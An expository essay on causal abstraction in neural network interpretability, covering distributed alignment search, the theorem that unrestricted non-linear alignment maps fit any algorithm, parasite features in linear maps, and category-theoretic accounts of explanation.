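An intervention sets a variable to some value regardless of its usual rule, then recomputes everything downstream. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a run on a different input, called the source. The original input is called the base. Stanford NLP's tutorial *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* uses the base BBCD and the source ABCC. In BBCD, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm outputs "no". If we replace B₁ with its value from ABCC, where the first pair differs, the algorithm treats both pairs as differing and outputs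 "yes", even though the objects in the base haven't changed.

To compare the two models, we need an alignment map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and Run gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two results must be equal. Choosing an ordinary input also counts as an intervention, so the condition covers matching outputs as well as much else.

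The simplest kind of alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, with no overlap, and ignores any neurons left over. Researchers call the result a constructive abstraction.

### A network small enough to check by hand

To show what a constructive abstraction looks like, Geiger and colleagues built a network for the puzzle and chose every weight themselves. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

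H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂), H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

H₃ = max(0, X₃ − X₄), H₄ = max(0, X₄ − X₃)

If the first pair matches, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The sum D₁ = H₁ + H₂ is therefore 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one, and D₂ = H₃ + H₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer contains the four values max(0, D₁ − D₂), max(0, D₂ − D₁), D₁ and D₂. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

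Y = max(0, |D₁ − D₂| − 0.99D₁ − 0.99D₂)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The last two weights have to be negative, because at +0.99 two differing pairs would give 1.98, a wrong "no". They also have to be slightly above −1, or a single differing pair would give 0 and the network would wrongly output "yes".

The alignment assigns H₁ and H₂ to B₁, and H₃ and H₄ to B₂. It translates equal values within a group as "same" and unequal values as "different". The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. Here is a normal run on (1, 1, 0, 0), followed by an interchange intervention that takes the values of H₁ and H₂ from a source whose first pair is 1, 0:

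| | Normal run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Network's output | 0, "yes" | 0.01, "no" |
| Algorithm's B₁ and B₂ | same, same | different, same |
| Algorithm's output | "yes" | "no" |

The weights prove that the algorithm fits, which one example can't do. H₁ and H₂ affect later layers only through their sum, so it makes no difference whether the first pair was (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the algorithm can leave out which member was larger. Any swap leaves D₁ and D₂ at 0 or 1, and the formula for Y gives the right answer for all four combinations of their values.

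The match fails if we set H₁ and H₂ both to 1. The two values are equal, so the alignment would translate them as "same" and the algorithm would output "yes". But D₁ is now 2 and the network outputs 0.02, which means "no". No real input puts the network in this state, and interchange interventions can't create it because they only copy values from real runs. A perfect score on interchange interventions therefore shows a match only for states that the network can reach in normal use.

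### Why neurons can be the wrong variables

Ordinary training doesn't usually produce such a tidy network. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the puzzle, representing each object as a list of random numbers. The network answered correctly for objects that weren't in its training data. According to a later paper on the mathematics of causal abstraction by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the weights of a network trained this way give no insight into whether it implements the three-step algorithm.

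The difficulty may be that each neuron carries part of both comparisons. The 2023 paper illustrates this with an even smaller network, which outputs "true" when two inputs are both 1. Its hidden neurons are

H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂

H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

and it outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. The obvious algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks that both are 1. Suppose we try to match these variables to H₁ and H₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first variable should make the output "true". But replacing H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too small, so the output stays "false".

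The network still implements the algorithm, though. The hidden vector (H₁, H₂) is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, so the first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34) and the second along (−0.34, 0.94). If we rotate the vector back, replace the first coordinate and rotate it forward again, we get about (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts. Testing only the neurons would have led us to reject a correct explanation, because the directions that represent the inputs don't line up with individual neurons.

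### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is a method for learning it. For a single variable, the intervention is

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

Here h_base and h_source are the activations of one layer on the two inputs, and R is a rotation. P₁ keeps the dimensions that the researcher assigned to the variable and replaces the rest with zeros, while P₀ does the opposite. The formula takes the variable's dimensions from the source and the other dimensions from the base, and R⁻¹ turns the combined vector back into neuron activations. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

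To find R, Geiger and colleagues ran the same swaps on the algorithm, which gave them the correct answer for every combination of base and source. They started with some rotation, swapped the activations, compared the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusted R by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement. They kept the network's weights fixed, so the search could change only how they divided up the layer.

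The resulting measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

(swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree) / (all swaps tested)

On a yes-or-no puzzle with balanced answers, guessing would score about 0.5. A score of 1 means that every swap had the predicted effect.

Researchers using the original method had to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca, and its main improvement was a version that also learns the number of dimensions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the method to look for the mechanism by which language models choose pronouns.

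### How well the algorithm fitted

Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms that all solve the puzzle perfectly but differ in what they store before the final step. The ranges below cover layers of 16 and 32 neurons and several choices for the number of dimensions.

| What the algorithm stores | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 | Groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
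| Whether each pair matches | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50 |

The psychologists' algorithm reached a perfect score in the first layer, while the algorithm that stores the first object did no better than guessing. The two algorithms produce identical outputs, so only the interventions could have distinguished them. The high scores for storing just the first comparison aren't evidence against the full algorithm, which also stores that comparison.

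The last column gives the best result from a search that assigned groups of neurons to the variables without any rotation. The neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73 for the full algorithm. These scores are much worse than the rotation's, but they don't quite prove that no grouping would work. There are about 43 million ways to assign each of 16 neurons to the first comparison, the second or neither, and the search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons. It missed the alignment that scored 0.73.

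The perfect score also came from giving each comparison eight dimensions, which together used up the whole 16-neuron layer. With one dimension each, the score was 0.88, and with two it was 0.97. Each figure is the best of three attempts at learning the rotation, measured on the same examples that the team used to learn it. Still, a score of 0.97 from four of the 16 dimensions is hard to explain unless the network keeps the two comparisons largely separate.

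As a control, the team applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large enough layer contains so many accidental patterns that even a rotation can isolate some that raise the score.

### A perfect score with a misleading label

An algorithm can pass every interchange test and still be a misleading description of what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, which they tested on pairs of sentences differing by one word. The task was to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing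 sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

The proposed algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the answer if it finds a negation. In BERT's ninth layer, DAS found an alignment with a perfect score, using 256 dimensions for the relation between the words and another 256 for negation. This seems to show that BERT had determined by this layer that "taxi" entails "car" and stored the result.

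The team then learned a second rotation to look for smaller parts within the supposed representation of entailment. They could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT was storing "taxi" and "car" separately, and a later layer could still have been working out the relation between them. Swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping their relation, so the original test couldn't distinguish a representation of the two words from a representation of the relation.

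The same check on the puzzle network gave the opposite result. When the team tried to extract the first object's identity from the representation of whether the first pair matched, the score was 0.50 to 0.51. The network seems to store the relation without the objects, as the psychologists' algorithm requires. This makes the puzzle a much better case for a knowledge structure than the perfect score alone would, because there is evidence for the concept of sameness, for its separation from particular objects, and for the step that combines two judgements of sameness into an answer.

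Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements for calling this internal pattern a representation of sameness: the pattern carries information about whether the objects match, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. The swaps provide direct evidence of the second. The third is harder to settle. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We could say that it follows the three-step algorithm but misrepresents that pair. Or we could write a more complicated algorithm with an exception for the pair, which would fit the network better and leave no error to explain. The team prefers the simpler algorithm because it may predict more about new cases. That is a sensible reason, but it means that the most accurate abstraction isn't always the best explanation.

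### What the method takes for granted

DAS can't discover an algorithm that nobody has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of approach "what-then-where", because the researcher first decides what the algorithm is and then looks for where the network carries it out. For the puzzle, psychologists had supplied a good candidate decades earlier, but most of what a language model does has no such candidate. Researchers also can't tell from a low score what a better algorithm would be. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the researcher picked the wrong layer, or that the search missed a good rotation.

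The method's results also depend on the inputs tested. A rotation might isolate "same" for shapes and faces but fail for arrows, so the pattern would represent sameness only within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues think good explanations should help predict behaviour on such new cases. They cite encouraging work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that locating an algorithm's variables in a language model helped predict how well the model would do on variants of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

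The assumption that matters most is about the alignment map. A rotation can find two separate comparisons in a layer only if they lie along separate directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible recoding, because some networks store information in forms that no rotation can separate, such as the concentric shells found in recurrent networks.

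A simple circuit shows how much this freedom permits. It computes the final answer directly from all four objects and copies it to the output. It separately computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. No part of the circuit computes whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this from the other two values, because the second pair matches exactly when the final answer equals the result for the first pair. This recoding is reversible, so under the general definition the circuit implements the three-step algorithm.

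Many people would say that the network doesn't implement the algorithm, since it never combines two comparisons. To imitate a change to the first comparison, we would have to replace the rule that produces the final answer, not just change a stored value. Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this an implementation, but they deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. They would also want the mapping to use parts native to how the system works, so that the same account applies to new inputs.

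*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that any algorithm can fit any network if unrestricted non-linear maps are allowed. The rotation in the puzzle network is a far more restricted map, and the result is convincing mainly because of that restriction.

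## The same test passed by untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can recode a layer in any reversible way, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The team also trained flexible maps that scored well on untrained networks with random weights.

### What the theorem assumes

Like most tests in practice, the theorem considers only swaps of values that occur in real runs, or in runs where someone has already made a swap. It assumes the following:

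1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This holds for all finite texts and all digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, the rest of the network can still reach every answer. For each answer, some activation vector makes the network prefer it to all the others, without a tie.
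4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, with earlier variables in earlier layers and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task, which is what makes the result so awkward for causal abstraction.

The assumption that no layer loses information is easier to satisfy than it looks. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, provided its activations are exact real numbers. Other networks can violate it, because a neuron that turns every negative total into zero may erase a difference between inputs. But when the team ran 1.28 million random inputs through a network trained on the equality puzzle, no two produced the same activations. The assumption that the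 network can produce every answer can also fail, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to rank every possible token first, though earlier work suggests this is rare.

### Why the proof works

Suppose we want to show that a network follows the three-step algorithm for the equality puzzle. We pick a layer and recode its activations so that one coordinate stands for B₁ (whether the first pair matches), another for B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and the rest for neither.

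We first choose the recoding so that each coordinate alone uniquely identifies the complete input. This is possible because there are only as many inputs as whole numbers, and there are far more real numbers than that. We can then read any variable from any coordinate. For example, to find B₁, we look at the first coordinate, identify the input it labels, and check whether that input's first pair matches.

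If BBCD is the base and ABCC is the source, replacing B₁ changes the first coordinate to the label for ABCC and leaves the others as labels for BBCD. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we are still free to choose which activation vector it turns back into. The first pair of ABCC differs and so does the second pair of BBCD, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". We therefore assign the mixture to an unused activation vector from which the network outputs "yes".

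We do the same for every other mixture. Any vector close enough to one that produces "yes" also produces "yes", and even a tiny region contains more vectors than there are mixtures. Each mixture can therefore have its own vector, which keeps the recoding reversible. If the algorithm's variables are spread over several layers, we repeat the procedure layer by layer and use the spare coordinates to preserve what earlier layers contained.

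The resulting map passes every interchange test, but the network hasn't compared B₁ with B₂. Whoever built the map made that comparison when choosing where each mixture should go. The network only had to keep inputs distinct and be able to output both answers.

The proof describes an idealised network, because a real computer stores each activation with limited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so one coordinate can label at most that many inputs. The map is also an enormous lookup table that nobody could write down. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if ordinary training can find maps with a similar effect.

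### Flexible maps on trained and random networks

For the flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks. Each layer of such a network splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G can be complicated functions, but the layer is easy to undo. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ gives x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then gives x₁. Adding layers or enlarging F and G makes the map more flexible. The rest of the method was distributed alignment search, as before. The team trained the map on 1.28 million swaps, kept the network fixed, and measured interchange intervention accuracy on 10,000 new swaps.

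The first experiment used the equality puzzle and a network of three 16-neuron layers that got more than 99% of answers right. Rotations produced the familiar pattern, with much lower scores in the last layer than in the first. A ten-layer reversible map scored almost perfectly in all three layers. The finding that the two comparisons are in the first layer therefore depends on using rotations, because a more powerful map can find or construct them in any of the three layers.

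The team then ran the same test on networks with random weights. The most flexible map scored over 80% on the first layer, where guessing would score about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

They also tested language models on indirect object identification, a standard name-prediction task. In a typical prompt, two friends named Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. The answer is B if the order is ABAB (A and B are introduced, then A gives something) and A if it is ABBA.

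The models came from Pythia, a family whose developers saved copies throughout training. The two larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the two smaller ones, with 31 million and 70 million, never did. Flexible maps still aligned the algorithm with all four. The fit was perfect for every model before training and somewhat worse for the two smaller models afterwards. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training confines the smaller models' activations to a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

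The 410-million-parameter model began to show some ability at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to one only with the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

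The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. They can still score well because the measure counts only runs with a swap, and after a swap the map can send the activations anywhere. Without a swap, the map recodes the activations and then restores them exactly, so the model's wrong answers stay wrong. Checking ordinary accuracy as well would therefore expose an untrained model, but not a trained model that gets the right answers by some other method, which is the case that matters most for explanation.

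Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores non-linearly. If they allow any map, every algorithm fits, and they have not agreed on where to set the limit between these extremes.

### The algorithm that still failed

The algorithm that stores the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map for this algorithm should exist, so the team investigated why the scores were low.

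The map was too weak. With the usual 1.28 million training swaps, it didn't exceed 55% even on the examples used to train it. With only 1,000, it scored over 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them. The network's activations still contained the information, since no two inputs had the same activations, but inputs that differed only in their objects had become very hard to tell apart. The table gives the smallest distances the team found between two inputs' activations, averaged over ten repetitions.

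| | Both comparisons give the same results | At least one comparison differs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The two distances differ by a factor of about two in the input and about 45 by the last layer. The network has kept the results of the comparisons well apart but pushed the objects close together, so a map that depends on the first object has to magnify tiny differences. During the first half of training, the team could partly align this algorithm, especially in the last layer, but the fit later faded. That would make sense if the network gradually compressed what it didn't need.

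The low score shows that some algorithms need a much more complicated map than others, even though all fit in principle. A larger map might succeed, so the score doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong. But it agrees with the evidence from rotations that the trained network keeps information about whether objects are the same and discards most information about the particular objects.

### Rocks, walls and suitable parts

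Philosophers had the same argument about physical objects decades earlier. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam's early account (1967) required only a mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a computation, with changes in one matching changes in the other. This requirement is too easy to satisfy, as Putnam later argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a rock passes through the physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and we want it to run a program that alternates between A and B. If we label s₁ and s₃ "A", and s₂ and s₄ "B", the rock goes from A to B to A to B, as the program requires. Other labels would make it run any other program of this simple kind. John Searle similarly argued that, on such an account, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right form.

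David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A computer running a program would also have done the right thing if its state or input had been different, and nothing about the labelled rock guarantees this. He recognised that this condition alone was too weak, since a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any program without inputs. A computation's state usually consists of several values, so he also required that a physical system implementing it have a suitable part for each value, and that the parts affect one another as the computation requires.

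Causal abstraction makes both of these requirements precise, but a similar problem returns. In Sutter and colleagues' proof, each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinate, and changing that coordinate has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. The problem is with the word "suitable". Chalmers surely wouldn't count such a coordinate as a part, because it labels the complete input and we can read or change it only by consulting a giant table that involves all the neurons in the layer.

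The theorem is also narrower than the claim about rocks, because it applies only to networks that preserve information about their inputs and can produce every answer. An ordinary rock does neither in any useful sense. But the usual objection to the claim about rocks is that the map would fail under other conditions, and that objection doesn't work against these networks because their map was built to get those cases right.

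In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study how much we can recode a system before it loses its parts. They consider abstractions that assign a separate block of coordinates to each concept, and prove that two kinds of change preserve every such abstraction: any reversible recoding inside a block, and any reordering of coordinates that keeps track of which block each belongs to. Every other recoding breaks at least one of these abstractions.

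Their simplest example has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. We replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match, and keep x₂ as y₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ equal to y₂, so an operation on one variable depends on the value of the other. Once a recoding mixes variables like this, we can no longer assume that changing one coordinate changes only one of the original variables.

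### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, and the experiments partly support this. Rotations couldn't raise the score in small untrained networks on the equality puzzle, and in Pythia the linear score rose as the model learned. A network's own layers can also easily use information stored as directions, but they may be unable to use information that only a ten-layer reversible network can extract.

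But the choice needs a justification from outside the test. Zaghw and colleagues' result doesn't provide one. If the blocks consist of neurons, a rotation usually mixes neurons from different blocks, which makes it one of the unsafe recodings. Researchers also can't use causal abstraction to show that a concept is stored linearly if they only look for linear storage. Sutter and colleagues say that the Pythia results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis in this case, but that they can't formalize this intuition. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing some of the task too.

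Researchers who study probes had the same dispute and never settled it. A powerful probe can predict almost any property from a layer because it can learn to compute the answer itself. In response, some researchers checked how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Others plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, or penalised the probe for its description length.

Plotting accuracy against complexity seems the most useful response for alignment maps as well. Some map fits both a trained network and a random one, but how simple that map can be differs between them. In Pythia, the simplest map that fit went from eight layers to one or two as the model learned the task. For the puzzle, the complexity of the map distinguished the algorithm that stores comparisons from the one that stores an object. This kind of comparison can show that one explanation needs a much simpler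 map than another, though it doesn't tell us how complex a map is too complex.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs, which a lookup table can't do. Sutter and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't guarantee success on new inputs. When they trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on prompts with entirely different names, the score was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model handles the order of names in general.

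This is the best evidence that generalisation can expose a bad explanation, but the equality puzzle shows that this depends on what is new in the test. The objects in that puzzle are lists of random numbers, so almost every object in the test swaps was new to the map, yet the flexible map still scored over 80% on random networks. A reversible neural network can learn to compare two lists of numbers, and a map that has learned this will also work on new objects. Testing on new inputs therefore catches a map that has memorised its answers, but not one that has learned to do the task in the network's place.

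Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to decide which maps to allow is through generalisation and prediction. A more demanding test of this kind is to predict when the network will succeed or fail. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used the variables they had located in language models to estimate whether a model's answer would be correct. One method checks whether swapping a variable has the effect it should have under the algorithm, and another reads the variable's value with a probe. On unfamiliar versions of a task, both predicted correctness better than methods that used features without regard to their causal role.

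Predicting a network's errors is harder to fake. A map that does the task itself would predict the right answer every time, even when the network is about to get it wrong. To predict the mistakes, an explanation has to capture something about how this network works and where it fails. But a good predictor of mistakes might only track how unusual an input is, so success doesn't establish every step of the proposed algorithm.

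### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions gives less protection than it seemed to. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect two things that a network keeps separate and make them look like one step of an algorithm. The paper calls such a false connection a parasite feature.

Their example starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). They add one neuron to it, which outputs −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. The model doesn't use a subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

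Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with positive values giving "are" and negative values giving "is". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both have the value −0.5 in this direction. With the gender neuron written first, the activations are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". An alignment map can choose the diagonal direction halfway between the two directions, (0.71, 0.71), as its variable. Replacing the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's moves the activations from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). The verb value is now positive, so the model continues "The man" with "are". We seem to have found a variable for gender that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

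This map was a rotation, but other linear maps make the trick easier. When a linear map swaps a single coordinate, the result is

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

Here r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between source and base, w is the direction along which it writes the change, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but a general linear map can read along the gender direction alone and write a change of any size in verb number.

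Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if the layer has one direction that separates the two kinds of input and another that steers the output, and if the gap between the two kinds is large enough compared with the variation within each. The conditions for rotations are stricter. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the gap must already be large enough to move the activations across the output boundary.

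Real models meet these conditions without any added neuron. The team mostly used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotated the whole layer, then applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, swapping the gender of the subject had a strong effect on the number of the verb across many layers. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map, and at the model's best layer each multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by roughly 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the rotation multiplied those odds by about 8 and the more flexible map by about 17.

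Nobody would seriously propose that gender determines whether English verbs are plural, so this parasite is harmless. A second one is more troubling because it resembles a sensible explanation. People who add 27 and 64 carry a 1 from the last digits, and a published benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models might use a carry variable in the same way. If they do, replacing the variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

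In Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right, rotations couldn't produce this effect but the slightly more flexible maps could. The team then trained maps that used the same information about carrying to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Each worked at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying can't really be why the model adds 3 or 7, so a successful change of 10 isn't good evidence that carrying is why it adds 10.

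The team also removed the two dimensions that the map used for the change of 10. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't depend much on those dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The experiment undermines the evidence for this carry variable, but the model might still represent the carry somewhere else, or in a form that no linear map can isolate.

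Testing on new inputs doesn't reliably catch parasites either. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B read a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and completed a statement about whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The team trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. With nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, swapping the type of subject still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The false connection carried over to new words because the directions for food, entertainment and sentiment apply to many words.

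The geometry of the two dimensions offers a better check. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to every part of this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the parasites, the two kinds of input differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In a genuine case, the model's output depends on the same difference that the map reads, even when nobody intervenes.

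The definition of a parasite is still open to dispute, because it requires the two directions to operate independently in the model, and the paper doesn't fully explain what that means. English grammar settles the question for gender and verbs. But carrying is relevant to the tens digit, so that case has to be judged on evidence such as the absurd changes and the removal test.

The equality puzzle is less open to this kind of mistake. Changing the first comparison from a match to a mismatch should turn "yes" into "no" when the second pair matches, and "no" into "yes" when it doesn't. A parasite that detected whether the first pair matched and pushed every answer the same way would fail on about half of the bases. To produce both effects, a direction's influence would have to depend on the second pair in just the way the algorithm requires, and it would then be much harder to argue that the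 network isn't using the comparison.

### Dormant directions and competing explanations

Parasite features resemble what Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier called an interpretability illusion, which also involves two directions. Activity along the first differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, because later layers don't use it. The second direction is normally dormant, with activity that hardly varies between inputs, but it would change the output if something activated it. Swapping activity between inputs along a direction that lies between the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second. The output changes as predicted, but through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

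Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that changing a direction that later layers ignore is not wrong in itself. A network may store a concept along a direction that only partly affects the next layer, and swapping the concept changes both the part that does and the part that doesn't. This seems right, so an explanation isn't false just because it involves an ignored direction. The reply doesn't apply to parasites, because neither direction has to be ignored or dormant. The model may use both all the time, for unrelated purposes.

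Even if every map is free of parasites, a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one available. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit one network, and that one algorithm could fit the same network in several places.

This matters more when the explanations conflict. An account of the puzzle network that includes only the first comparison is compatible with one that includes both. But a calculator can't compute the same sum both by keeping a running total and by doing a single multiplication without one. When two conflicting algorithms both pass, the swaps haven't yet tested the point on which they differ. Researchers then need an intervention for which the two algorithms would give different outputs, or a reason to reject one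 of the maps.

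## Category theory as a language for explanations

Causal abstraction requires two routes, one through the network and one through the algorithm, to give the same result. Category theory deals with such requirements in general. Several groups have used it to define what an explanation of a neural network is, how the explanation relates to the network's parts, and when one correct explanation is better than another.

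### Two routes to the same bill

A shop's bill illustrates the main ideas. The instructions for working it out, "add up the prices, then add 10% tax", form a small category whose objects are the prices, the subtotal and the amount due. The arrow "add" runs from the prices to the subtotal, and the arrow "tax" runs from the subtotal to the amount due. Their composite is "add, then tax".

These instructions are only words until something carries them out. A till that works in euros supplies a set of possible amounts for each object and a function for each arrow, such as multiplying by 1.1 for "tax". A functor is a mapping of this kind from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, keeps identity arrows as identity arrows, and respects composition:

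F(tax ∘ add) = F(tax) ∘ F(add)

In other words, what the till does for "add, then tax" must be the same as what it does for "add" followed by what it does for "tax".

A second till follows the same instructions in dollars, so it is another functor from the same category. Suppose a euro is worth 1.20 dollars and a customer buys items priced at 10 and 20 euros. The euro till gives 33 euros, which we can convert to 39.60 dollars. If we instead convert the prices to 12 and 24 dollars first, the dollar till also gives 39.60 dollars. A diagram of arrows commutes if all routes between the same two points give the same result, as these two do. A natural transformation is a set of conversions, one for each object, that commutes in this way with every arrow.

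Rounding to whole euros doesn't commute with adding. Prices of 2.40 and 3.40 add up to 5.80, which rounds to 6, but rounding them first gives 2 + 3 = 5. Someone who knows only the rounded prices can't reliably work out the rounded total. A high-level description of a neural network can fail in the same way, by leaving out details that affect later steps.

A commuting diagram can explain why an answer is correct without explaining how a machine computed it. In the shop example, the diagram shows why 39.60 dollars is the correct amount, but not whether the shop converted the currency first or last.

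### Describing things by their relations

Category theory appeals to people who want to describe a model's concepts without describing its neurons, because it doesn't depend on what objects are made of. One of its basic results, the Yoneda lemma, implies that an object's arrows to all the objects in its category determine everything about it that can be expressed in the category.

Yuan (2023), in *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence*, builds a theory of intelligent systems on this idea. The system has a "world category" containing the people, things and knowledge it is aware of, with the relations among them as arrows. It never stores an object X directly. A neural network F turns X into a vector, and a fixed function k, such as the inner product, recovers the relations between two objects from their vectors:

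relations from X to Y = k(F(X), F(Y))

A finite network could therefore represent relations among infinitely many objects, and could learn about an object it had never observed by learning how other objects relate to it.

This is close to the idea of a knowledge structure, but the lemma applies only after someone has specified the category, so we can't use it to find out which relations a trained network uses. An inner product is a number, and a researcher still has to work out whether that number represents similarity, a family relation or nothing in particular in the network. Yuan mainly describes how an intelligent system could be organised, which leaves open whether existing networks are organised that way.

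### Drawing a model as boxes and wires

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, applies category theory more directly to explanation. It separates a model's structure from its semantics, much as the bill's instructions are separate from the tills.

A string diagram represents the structure, with each wire standing for an object and each box for an arrow. Joining boxes end to end means doing one thing after another, and placing them side by side means doing both in parallel. A functor then assigns each wire a space of values and each box a computation, such as a function, a table of probabilities or a quantum process. The same diagram can therefore describe both a neural network and a quantum circuit.

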